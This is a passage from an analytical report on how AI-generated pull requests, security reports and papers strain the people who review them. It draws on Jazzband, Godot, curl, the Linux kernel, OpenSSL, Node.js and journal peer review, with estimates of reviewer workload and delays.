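Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for open-source projects that require two approvals. None of these studies separates projects by the number of approvals they need, and neither the survey nor Afroz and colleagues' analysis gives queue lengths or times to first response before and after 2025. The claim that committee review falls behind sooner than single-person decisions therefore rests on queueing theory. Most of the data needed to test it already exist, because GitHub records when someone opens, reviews, merges or closes each pull request. A researcher could compare projects that require one approval with similar projects that require two to see whether waiting times grew faster in the second group as submissions rose.

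### Jazzband

Without such a comparison, two projects' accounts of their own difficulties help show what overload consists of. Jannis Leidel founded Jazzband in 2015 to share the work of maintaining Python software. Every member could change code and merge pull requests in its projects. It grew to 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects over its lifetime. On 14 March 2026, Jazzband announced that it was closing and had stopped accepting members (Jazzband, 2026).

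Leidel's first explanation is the "slopocalypse", his word for the flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues on GitHub. He writes that it made open membership and shared access "untenable". His reasoning is mostly about security. Jazzband was designed on the assumption that the worst likely event was a member accidentally merging the wrong pull request, and he was no longer willing to give every newcomer the power to change code. But he doesn't say how many AI-generated submissions Jazzband itself received. Instead, he writes that one in ten AI-generated pull requests meets project standards, without naming a source, and mentions the collapse in valid reports at another project, curl.

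The rest of the announcement describes problems that began long before, and Leidel, posting on social media as jezdez (2026), wrote that "the cracks were older than that". Members shared the code, but every project transfer, project lead appointment and infrastructure decision went through him. Volunteers who offered to help with administration drifted away, and he blames himself for not giving them a structure to work in. As early as 2017, people had asked whether the arrangement could last. In 2021 he presented a plan to enlarge the management team and raise money, but almost none of it happened. Projects had also started to leave.

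AI-generated submissions therefore seem to explain why Jazzband closed when it did and why it could no longer admit everyone, but they don't explain why it had to close altogether. A healthier organisation could have restricted access to members it knew. Leidel points to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators and 15 active projects, which has taken over several Jazzband projects.

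Jazzband, sometimes cited as an example of group maintenance failing under AI slop, didn't use committee review. One member's approval was enough to merge a change, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, so a larger membership meant more people who might let a bad change through. Requiring two established members to approve each merge would have addressed part of Leidel's security concern, but it would have meant more reviewing by volunteers who were already hard to find. Under Jazzband's plan for winding down, projects move to another group, a new organisation or their lead's personal account. The last option moves a project from shared maintenance to an account in one person's name.

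### Godot

Godot, a free video game engine, has too few people who can review pull requests. Its maintainers started complaining publicly about AI slop in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* (2026) quotes Rémi Verschelde, one of the most senior maintainers, as writing that they had to "second guess every PR from new contributors, multiple times per day". The only workable remedy he could think of was more funding to pay maintainers.

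An indie game engine project had more than 4,600 open pull requests, according to Briefly's *Indie Game Engine Maker Calls AI Code Bombardment A Shitshow*, a digest of press coverage. This is one of the few backlog figures for any project, but it is hard to interpret. There is no earlier count to compare it with, so the share of the backlog added by AI can't be determined. The average wait is also unknown because it depends on how many pull requests arrive each week. By Little's law, it would be 46 weeks at 100 arrivals a week and 23 weeks at 200.

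In a statement on its contribution policy, the Godot project says it had already been overwhelmed for several years before AI made pull requests easier to produce (Godot, 2026). It attributes a large part of the backlog to its small number of qualified reviewers, and some of it to healthy caution about new features. Because the number of reviewers stayed the same as AI made pull requests easier to produce, the project could no longer ignore a shortage it had previously "successfully ignored".

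AI slop may also reduce the time reviewers are willing to give. Godot's volunteers put up with tedious reviews partly because they are teaching someone who may later become a maintainer. When an AI system wrote the code, the feedback teaches nobody, and Godot's statement calls the work demoralising. This resembles the fall in reviewer capacity that *The Verification Bottleneck* predicts, although Godot reports a loss of motivation and not yet a loss of reviewers.

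Godot responded by limiting submissions. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests now needs a maintainer's permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring of the code. The project already banned accounts run by autonomous agents, and it decided to forbid using AI to write substantial pieces of code. It also decided to write down its existing rule that a human must approve every pull request before it is merged. The rule requires only one human approval, and a second would take more time from the same few reviewers, whose time Godot already calls its largest bottleneck.

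## Security reports and the teams that check them

A slow review of a security report can leave a flaw in software that millions of people already use, which is more serious than delaying an improvement in a pull request. Security teams therefore have less freedom to let a backlog grow. They also find it harder to clear one by rejecting submissions quickly.

### How a team handles a report

The best-documented security team belongs to curl, a tool and programming library for transferring data over the internet. The software has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes about the project's security work on his blog.

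For most of the project's recent history, senders have submitted reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform for security reports. As Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* explains, only the sender and curl's security team can read a report at first. In 2025 the team consisted of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually replied within an hour, according to Stenberg. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, and other posts, describes what happens next:

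1. The team tries to reproduce the problem, ideally by running a script that the sender has supplied.
2. If the problem is real, the team decides whether an attacker could use it and grades its severity as low, medium, high or critical.
3. Someone writes and tests a fix, and works out which versions contain the flaw.
4. The team gives the flaw a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and writes an advisory explaining it to users.
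5. The project publishes the advisory together with a release that contains the fix.

In coordinated disclosure, the project and whoever reported the flaw keep the details private until the project releases a fix, so that users can install it as soon as attackers can read about the flaw.

A maintainer can close a pull request simply because the project doesn't want the change, and a mistaken rejection leaves the software no worse than before. A security report makes a claim about software already in use. To reject it safely, someone has to establish that the flaw doesn't exist or that nobody can exploit it. A few failed attacks don't establish this, whereas one working attack is enough to confirm a flaw. The encryption project OpenSSL explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that ruling out a reported flaw is often harder than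 confirming a real one.

Wrongly accepting a report also does harm, because every CVE for curl means checks and updates for security teams around the world. Stenberg thinks the project should not ignore that work. Wrongly accepting or rejecting a report mainly harms people outside the project, which is a good reason to have several people assess each one.

Even a correct rejection may not end the team's work. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checked certificates for host names that begin with a dot, but the team considered an attack too unlikely to deserve a CVE. The sender appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times between February and June 2026 before MITRE upheld it. Each time he could link to the team's recorded discussion, which showed that they had made the decision together.

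### Curl's false reports in 2025

Curl was already using a form of committee review when AI slop arrived. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of the seven team members, for perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes up to three hours each. A report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. A middle estimate is 3.5 person-hours, assuming an average of 3.5 people spending an hour each.

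In earlier years, somewhat more than 15 per cent of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. From the start of 2025 the share was below 5 per cent, Stenberg wrote when he announced the end of curl's bug bounty, a programme that paid for valid reports. Dividing the time per report by these shares gives the checking time for each confirmed vulnerability:

| Time per report | Person-hours per confirmed vulnerability at 15% | At 5% |
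|---|---|---|
| Low: 1.5 person-hours | 10 | 30 |
| Middle: 3.5 person-hours | 23 | 70 |
| High: 12 person-hours | 80 | 240 |

These hours exclude repairs. The range is wide because Stenberg gave only rough times, but the threefold increase holds however long each report took, provided that time did not change. At the 5 per cent rate, even one person spending an hour on each report would have spent 20 hours per confirmed vulnerability, nearly as many as the group spent at 15 per cent.

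Obvious AI slop accounted for only part of the low share of confirmed reports. It made up about 20 per cent of submissions in the first half of 2025, and removing all of it would have raised the confirmed share from 5 to just over 6 per cent. Most of the other failed reports had no clear signs of AI, although Stenberg often suspected it. He also considered another possible explanation, that researchers had found the easy flaws during the bounty's first five years.

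The team received about two reports a week on average in 2025, but eight in one week that July. Stenberg works on curl full time, while his colleagues might have three hours a week for it. If he takes part in every assessment, the other six share the remaining places equally, and each assessment takes an hour, then checking two reports a week uses 28 per cent of each colleague's three hours. Checking eight uses 111 per cent, not counting time spent on fixes. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his email *Daniel's week* that he felt he had done nothing but handle security reports in a December week with twelve HackerOne submissions, none of them confirmed.

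In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg described several ways he had tried to discourage bad reports. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. The bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities by July 2025, about $1,100 each, so by then the unpaid time spent checking reports was probably worth more than the rewards.

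### More genuine reports in 2026

After a month of taking reports on GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, and the submissions were suddenly much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." The share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15 to 16 per cent, although almost every sender now used AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

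Ending the bounty may have helped, but it can't fully explain the trend, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw it too. Better AI models probably explain much of it. The return of valid reports suggests that researchers had not run out of flaws to find.

By May the team was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). Each genuine report needed a patch, an investigation of when the flaw entered the code, a detailed advisory and discussion with the sender. Stenberg doesn't say how long this work takes. The table below assumes 16 hours per vulnerability and uses the earlier middle estimate for checking. For May, it assumes seven reports a week, with 15 per cent confirmed.

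| Per week | Mid-2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Person-hours of checking | 7 | 24.5 |
| Person-hours of repair | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Total person-hours | 8.6 | 41.3 |

The team's total work rises almost fivefold, even though checking time per confirmed vulnerability falls from 70 hours to 23. False reports can waste a lot of time but need no further work once the team closes them, while valid reports create more work after the team confirms them.

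As repair takes up more of the work, cutting the number of readers also saves a smaller share of it. If one person checked each report instead of 3.5, the total would be 3.6 hours a week in 2025 and 23.8 in 2026. Committee review therefore multiplies the total by 2.4 in 2025 and by 1.7 in 2026.

The repair estimate is probably too low because it leaves out ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described a bug that was not a vulnerability. With confirmed vulnerabilities included, well over half of all reports gave the team something to fix.

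Curl's later counts kept rising. In May it had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record, and by 12 June it had 18, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week*. The 14 October release fixed 22 more, which Stenberg (2026) discussed in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. In April Stenberg had thought the year's total might approach 50, but by November it was 81, as many as the bounty had produced from 2019 to July 2025. The comparison isn't exact because the 2026 total includes flaws from any source, such as AI scans that the project had invited.

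The people who did this work were getting tired. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, that his wife had expressed concern about it for the first time, and that he might soon have to cut his hours.

### Linux, OpenSSL and Node.js

The private security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar history. In *Significant raise of reports*, longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This then rose to around ten a week, and the increase was AI slop. From the beginning of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day. Most of these reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers.

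The list also began to receive duplicates every day, because different people were finding the same bugs. By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called it "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him as writing that people spent their time forwarding reports or pointing out that someone had already fixed the bug. These replies are short, but somebody has to recognise the duplicate first, and two AI-written reports of the same bug may look quite different.

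The Linux kernel's documentation now tells senders to treat bugs found with AI as public and to send them directly to the relevant maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost unmanageable*. Torvalds argued that such bugs are hardly secret if anyone with the same tool can find them. The change reduces the load on the shared list, but whoever maintains that part of the code, rather than a group, now has to make the first assessment.

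OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by August 2026. The project received just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months and published 43 CVEs from them, about one in ten. That share is lower than curl's in spring 2026, so better AI tools have not made most reports valid everywhere.

A lower volume of reports was too much for the team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. The team received more than 30 between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. That is about seven a week, roughly what curl's team received in May, but many of the Node.js reports were of low quality. The project responded by accepting HackerOne reports only from people with a good enough record there. It still had plenty of genuine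 vulnerabilities to fix, and issued two security releases covering 17 CVEs between December and March, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project.

### Unfixed findings from AI scans

AI companies have also begun searching open-source code for vulnerabilities in bulk. By June 2026, Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and report 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Outside security firms had checked the findings before maintainers received them.

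Over about nine weeks, Anthropic reported roughly 25 vulnerabilities a day and projects visibly fixed about 1.5 a day. Maintainers typically acknowledged reports in about five hours, so most of the delay came afterwards. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security company Tuskira's analysis of these figures.

Tuskira's ratio of 16.5 reports to each fix is the 6 per cent patch rate expressed another way. It includes reports that had only just arrived. If Anthropic sent them at a steady rate, half were less than five weeks old. The ratio may also miss some fixes, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The average project had received fewer than six reports. The figures show that finding flaws was much faster than fixing them, but not how many flaws will remain unfixed for long.

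Maintainers may receive more reports, because Anthropic had reported only about 7 per cent of the 23,019 findings from its scans. If the outside firms check findings faster, they will shorten their own queue but lengthen the maintainers'.

On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects on request, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg filed them over several days to reduce the load on the team. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. One rejected report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

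When Stenberg wrote about the batch later that month, eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed. The curl team had fixed nearly three quarters of them in a few weeks, but it has a full-time lead developer, which few projects do. Stenberg also points out that the team had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11 per cent confirmed in this batch isn't directly comparable with the 15 per cent in April.

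A sender can do more of the checking before contacting a project. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. This spares maintainers most of the false reports, but they still have to deal with the genuine ones. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that volume across all programmes using HackerOne reached a record high in the third quarter of 2026. The platform also processed more reports than ever, but that doesn't measure how many flaws the projects fixed.

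### The cost of delay

While a valid report waits, an attacker may independently find the same flaw. The duplicate reports on the kernel list suggest that this has become more likely. Nobody knows the rate, but if attackers had a 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw each month, they would have a 34 per cent chance of finding it within four months. If 20 such flaws each waited four months, attackers would find about seven of them on average.

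Committee review adds little to this delay when a team can put urgent reports first. On 15 September 2026, curl received a report of a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and released the fix on 14 October. It spent nearly all of those 29 days preparing a careful release, so using a single assessor instead of a committee could have saved a few hours at most. Having more people read each report causes longer delays indirectly, by taking time from the few people who also write the fixes.

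After a fix is published, users remain exposed until they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a fix running in a company's systems. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who says AI agents can also work from public clues that appear before the official announcement. He argues for faster patches and releases because secrecy now protects users for less time.

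Exhausted teams may accept some of the risk of delay in order to recover. The curl project took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with support contracts. A report ready on the first day would have waited 33 days to be read, whereas the CVE programme's rules require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt relieved almost at once and that no emergency had come up. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but said he would be surprised if they had.

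As reports kept coming, curl moved all low- and medium-severity ones to its public issue tracker on 26 October, where anyone can comment on the assessment or help with the fix. Only high and critical reports stay private. The team could quickly place over 90 per cent of past submissions below high severity, so most reports are now handled in public. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it. Curl has responded to overload by opening its assessments to more people, while the kernel project has sent many of its reports to individual maintainers.

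## Journals and conferences with more papers and fewer willing reviewers

Journals and conferences combined individual and group decisions long before AI-generated submissions. An editor can desk-reject a paper in much less time than outside review takes, so a journal with too many papers can cope by desk-rejecting more of them.

### From submission to decision

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes how *Organization Science*, a management journal, reviews submissions. A managing editor checks each paper for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor with broad knowledge of the subfield decides whether it should go further and chooses a senior editor who knows the topic better. The senior editor either desk-rejects the paper or sends it to outside reviewers. An editor makes the final decision after the reviewers report.

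The editors form a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. The reviewers work more like a committee, but they only give advice. An editor has to answer for a decision made before or after outside review, although after review the editor can at least point to the reviewers' reports.

Selective journals relied heavily on screening before language models could write papers. *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) gives desk-rejection rates of about 60 per cent for *Nature* and, in 2016, 80 per cent for *Nature Microbiology*.

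A small increase in the desk-rejection rate can free a lot of reviewer time. Suppose three reviewers spend two hours each on every paper sent to them, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume for NeurIPS. If the editor desk-rejects half of all submissions, the average submission takes three reviewer hours. If the editor desk-rejects 60 per cent, the average falls to 2.4 hours, so the same reviewers can handle 25 per cent more submissions, though the editor still has to screen them all.

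### Growth in submissions

Recent growth has often been that large or larger. Peter Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck*, the economic model mentioned earlier, collects figures published by Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the biggest academic publishers, and by arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The conference totals for 2025 and the 2026 total for ICML, a machine-learning conference, come from *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026). The 2026 NeurIPS total is the one Arbuzov and colleagues use.

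| | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 million | over 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature, 2024 to 2025 | under 2.4 million (implied) | 3.1 million | over 30% |
| arXiv, 2024 to 2025 | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 to 2026 | 21,575 | 30,709 | 42% |
| ICML, 2025 to 2026 | 12,107 | 24,371 | 101% |

By comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of published papers grew by 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century.

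The rows don't all count the same thing. A paper rejected by one journal and sent to another can appear twice in the publishers' totals, while arXiv normally counts it once. Some of the gap between arXiv and the publishers may therefore come from papers being submitted to more journals. ArXiv also covers fewer fields, so the size of this effect is unclear.

AI can't explain all of this growth. Many universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that submissions were already climbing before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ICML and NeurIPS publish AI research, a field that would probably have attracted more papers even if nobody had used AI to write them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, and they warn that the fact that papers have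 become easier to produce does not by itself establish that AI caused a rise in submissions.

Comparisons between authors give somewhat better evidence. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025, summarised by Gartenberg and colleagues) found that authors who adopted AI posted 36 per cent more papers on three large preprint sites than authors who didn't. Adopters may already have been more ambitious, which could explain part of the difference. The data end in June 2024, when AI tools were much weaker.

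ICML's 12,264 additional papers would need about 74,000 more reviewer hours, assuming three two-hour reviews per paper. The conference could ask any new authors to review, but it gains no reviewers if existing authors are each submitting more. Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an online journal, tripled in a year, and its editors complained that many individuals had sent four to six papers within one or two weeks, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026). The journal has since introduced a quota.

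### AI-written papers at one journal

*Organization Science* has published the most detailed record of what happened to AI-written papers after submission. Gartenberg and colleagues, the journal's AI task force, analysed all 6,957 first-round submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They also examined 10,389 reviews, the 79 per cent that reviewers entered as text instead of uploading as PDFs.

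Submissions were 42 per cent higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release. If AI was already increasing submissions in 2023, the rise over a true pre-ChatGPT baseline would be larger. For comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic had raised submissions by 20 per cent.

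To measure AI use, the task force ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how far AI contributed to a text. It then sorted the papers into four bands. These are the outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
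| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues report that editors desk-rejected 62 per cent of papers above the 30 per cent line and 43 per cent of those below it, a difference of 19 percentage points. Yet they describe the difference as nearly 30 points, and only the papers scoring above 70 per cent come close to that.

Papers above the 30 per cent line made up a quarter of submissions and a third of desk rejections, but only 18 per cent of the papers that went to outside reviewers. Screening therefore shifted part of the extra work from reviewers to editors.

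The last column probably makes AI-heavy papers look worse than they are. Of the 144 papers in the top band that editors sent for review, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited for revision. Many were presumably still under review, because AI-heavy papers tend to be recent. Among papers with either outcome, reviewers and editors invited revision for 15 per cent in the top band and 23 per cent in the lowest. The bands differ more in how often editors rejected papers without sending them for review.

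According to Gartenberg and colleagues, heavily AI-generated papers account for nearly all of the rise in submissions, but the number of papers with little or no AI text fell over the same period. Some authors who would have submitted anyway must have started writing with AI, which moves their papers into a higher AI-text band without adding to the total. The bands therefore can't show how many of the additional papers exist only because of AI.

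It is also unclear whether AI text itself marks a worse paper or whether weaker authors use more of it. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison can use only authors with several submissions, so it might miss a real effect. Papers whose authors all worked in countries where English isn't the native language also had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of AI use by almost a third.

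Detection adds its own uncertainty, though false alarms are rare. In an independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts and missed between 0.5 and 4 per cent of AI-written ones. The test used models from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to catch. A bigger problem is that an abstract is a small part of a paper. When the task force scored the full text of about 230 manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI text throughout, but some with low-scoring abstracts also had AI text in the body. Pangram also can't detect AI use in data analysis or background research, so a careful study that its author polished with a chatbot may get the same score as a paper that an AI system produced from start to finish.

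The incentive to publish seems to have strengthened the effect. In 2005, a university began ranking business schools by their output in a well-known list of journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools whose output in those journals then jumped with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the schools that had responded strongly. The researchers acknowledge that this measure of incentives is rough, but it was fixed long before ChatGPT existed, so AI use can't have influenced it.

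### Invitations to review

Journals need reviewers for the papers that pass screening, but the people they invite increasingly decline. Silverchair, which owns the submission system ScholarOne, analysed eight years of its records. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) reports that potential reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. Editors now send 4.5 invitations for each acceptance, up from 2.3 in 2018 according to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*. That article ends the comparison in 2025 rather than 2024, so the end year is uncertain.

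Reviewers are accepting about the same number of reviews in total, because the number of invitations roughly doubled, and slightly more, as the acceptance rate halved. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54 per cent, so the average person in it accepts roughly a third fewer reviews than in 2018. Submissions to journals using ScholarOne have kept growing while the total amount of reviewing has apparently grown little. This would help explain why, as Silverchair reports, desk-rejection rates have risen with submission volume.

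Silverchair sells services to publishers, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem, but in its report the company is somewhat skeptical of talk of a crisis and concludes that peer review still mostly works. It attributes part of the decline to editors inviting the wrong people. Reviewers found through personal relationships accepted invitations more often than those found any other way, and reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accepted more often than those in the United States, Britain and western Europe. Editors may therefore be able to find some of the missing reviewers outside their usual networks.

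The decline also began too early for AI to have started it. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015. In a 2016 survey cited by Felisi et al. (2026), 75 per cent of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job.

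Conferences have less trouble with refusals because reviewers usually join a programme committee and then receive a batch of papers. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 researchers, who rarely turned down conference invitations but often declined those from journals. They each wrote an estimated 25 to 32 reviews per year, about two thirds of them for conferences. At two hours per review, that is 50 to 64 hours a year. Two thirds of the respondents called their load high or very high, and 110 of the 120 named workload as an obstacle to writing better reviews. These figures may overstate the typical load, since people who answer a survey about reviewing probably review more than most.

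### Time to a decision

Papers sent out for review wait much longer for a decision than papers the editor rejects without review. Boos gives an average of 13 weeks from submission to first decision under traditional peer review. The figure comes from an earlier publication and may predate the recent growth in submissions.

The meaning of the 91-day average depends on whether it includes desk rejections. Suppose a journal desk-rejects half of its papers after one week. If 91 days is the average for all submissions, reviewed papers wait an average of 175 days. If it covers only reviewed papers, the average for all submissions is 49 days. A journal that includes desk rejections in its average can therefore report faster decisions by desk-rejecting more papers, even if reviewed papers wait as long as before.

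A typical time for desk rejections is harder to establish, but the steps they skip give some idea of how much faster they are. According to Silverchair, editors wait a combined 407 days per 100 invitations for people who eventually decline or never reply. At 4.5 invitations per reviewer, an editor who asks one person at a time spends about 18 days waiting on such people before finding a reviewer. If the editor searches for three reviewers in parallel, the last will agree and can start reviewing after about 34 days, assuming that search times vary like the response times in the earlier quorum example. Editors can shorten the search by inviting several candidates for each place, but they may get more reviews than they need.

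Unlike most journals, most large conferences decide on all papers by a fixed date, so even a badly overloaded conference can announce every decision on time. When submissions double, a conference has to find twice as many reviewers, give each reviewer more papers, or accept less careful reading.

### How less accurate review attracts weaker papers

Less careful reading may in turn attract more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model this feedback loop in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In their model, as *The Verification Bottleneck* summarises it, more submissions strain reviewers, their judgements become less accurate, and the lower accuracy encourages still more submissions.

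The last step requires authors to have some idea of how good their papers are and to weigh the chance of acceptance against the effort of submitting. The numbers from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose a publication is worth 100 hours of an author's time, and producing and submitting a weak paper takes 15. A majority of three careful readers, each right 80 per cent of the time, wrongly accepts 10.4 per cent of weak papers. The expected benefit is 10.4 hours, less than the 15 required, so the author doesn't submit. If overload lowers each reader's accuracy to 70 per cent, the chance of acceptance rises to 21.6 per cent and submitting becomes worthwhile.

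Good papers also add to the load, because hurried reviewers reject more of them. If every good paper is resubmitted until it is accepted, it needs an average of 1.12 submissions with careful reviewers and 1.28 with hurried ones, an increase of 14 per cent.

AI can start this cycle before accuracy has fallen. If it cuts the time needed to produce the weak paper from 15 hours to five, the author gains by submitting even to careful reviewers. *Organization Science* looks more like this case. Its editors rejected AI-heavy papers at higher rates than others, so authors had little reason to think the journal had become easier to get into, but the papers kept coming. The feedback loop could still occur at other journals, or later at this one.

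There is little direct evidence that review has become less accurate. Boos reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Several reviewers therefore missed errors they could have found by looking up the references. But these papers were only about 1 per cent of those accepted, and reviewers may never have checked references very carefully. The two NeurIPS experiments, in 2014 and 2021, found about the same level of disagreement between committees, even though the conference had grown in between. Both took place before ChatGPT, however.

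The loop can also reverse. If review becomes more precise, weak papers are less likely to be accepted, so fewer authors submit them and reviewers have more time for each remaining paper. Liu and Tan (2026), whom Achim also cites, examine how greater precision can interrupt the cycle.

### How cheap papers can drive reviewers away

In Achim's own model, peer review can deteriorate even if the number of researchers submitting papers stays the same. It assumes the following:

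- Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor doesn't.
- The editor can see a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. A larger scope costs more to produce and takes longer to review.
- The editor decides how deeply reviewers examine papers of each scope, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from their time. Verified knowledge is the scientific value that review establishes.
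- Reviewers volunteer more time when the average hour of reviewing verifies more knowledge. AI doesn't change the value of the other things they could do with that time.

Scope works as a signal because ambitious papers are expensive. A weaker researcher sticks to a modest paper as long as

benefit of the review that ambitious papers receive − benefit of the review that modest papers receive ≤ extra cost of producing an ambitious paper

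Suppose a weaker researcher would do up to 20 hours of extra work to get the deeper review, and an ambitious paper takes 50 hours more than a modest one. Writing the ambitious paper to imitate a stronger researcher isn't worthwhile at that point, but it becomes worthwhile if AI reduces the extra work to five hours.

The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, but reviewers then have more to check. Achim proves that if the editor keeps the reward for an ambitious paper at any fixed size and still verifies something in those papers, the reviewer time needed eventually exceeds any finite supply. The editor can instead shrink the reward by treating papers more alike, but then strong papers get less scrutiny than they deserve and weak ones get more. Once papers are easy enough to produce, an hour of reviewing therefore establishes no more knowledge than before, and often less.

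When poorer screening makes reviewing less productive, reviewers offer less time, which makes the loss of verified knowledge larger. Suppose, as a simple model, that verified knowledge grows with the square root of reviewer hours, and that the burden of each additional hour is proportional to the hours reviewers already give. If poorer screening reduces the knowledge gained from any given number of hours by 10 per cent, reviewers supply about 7 per cent fewer hours and verified knowledge falls by 13 per cent in total.

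The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Imitating good papers is then pointless, and making papers easier to produce never reduces reviewer time or verified knowledge. It can increase both, since research that used to take too much effort becomes worth doing. The decline in the main model therefore comes entirely from the editor's difficulty in telling good papers from bad ones. Anything that helps editors tell them apart at the first stage, such as a reliable automated check, becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce.

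Real editors fall between these two cases. According to Achim, Kusumegi and colleagues found that human-written manuscripts were more likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while AI-assisted manuscripts were less likely to be. Good prose has therefore become a poor guide to quality. But the desk rejections at *Organization Science* suggest that editors who assess more than the prose can still recognise many weak papers.

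Nobody has measured how close peer review is to the point where the decline begins. The model applies only to sufficiently advanced technology, and even then reviewer time may level off instead of continuing to fall. Reviewers are accepting fewer invitations, which looks like the predicted withdrawal, but that trend started two decades ago, so it is weak evidence for the model. Achim treats authors and reviewers as separate groups, though they are largely the same people. He argues that including this overlap would make the problem worse, because researchers who spend more time writing papers have less time to review them.

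### Reviews written by AI

The model's weakest assumption may be that AI doesn't change how much work it takes to review a paper. Reviewers can use language models too, and those who feel overloaded can have one do the whole review.

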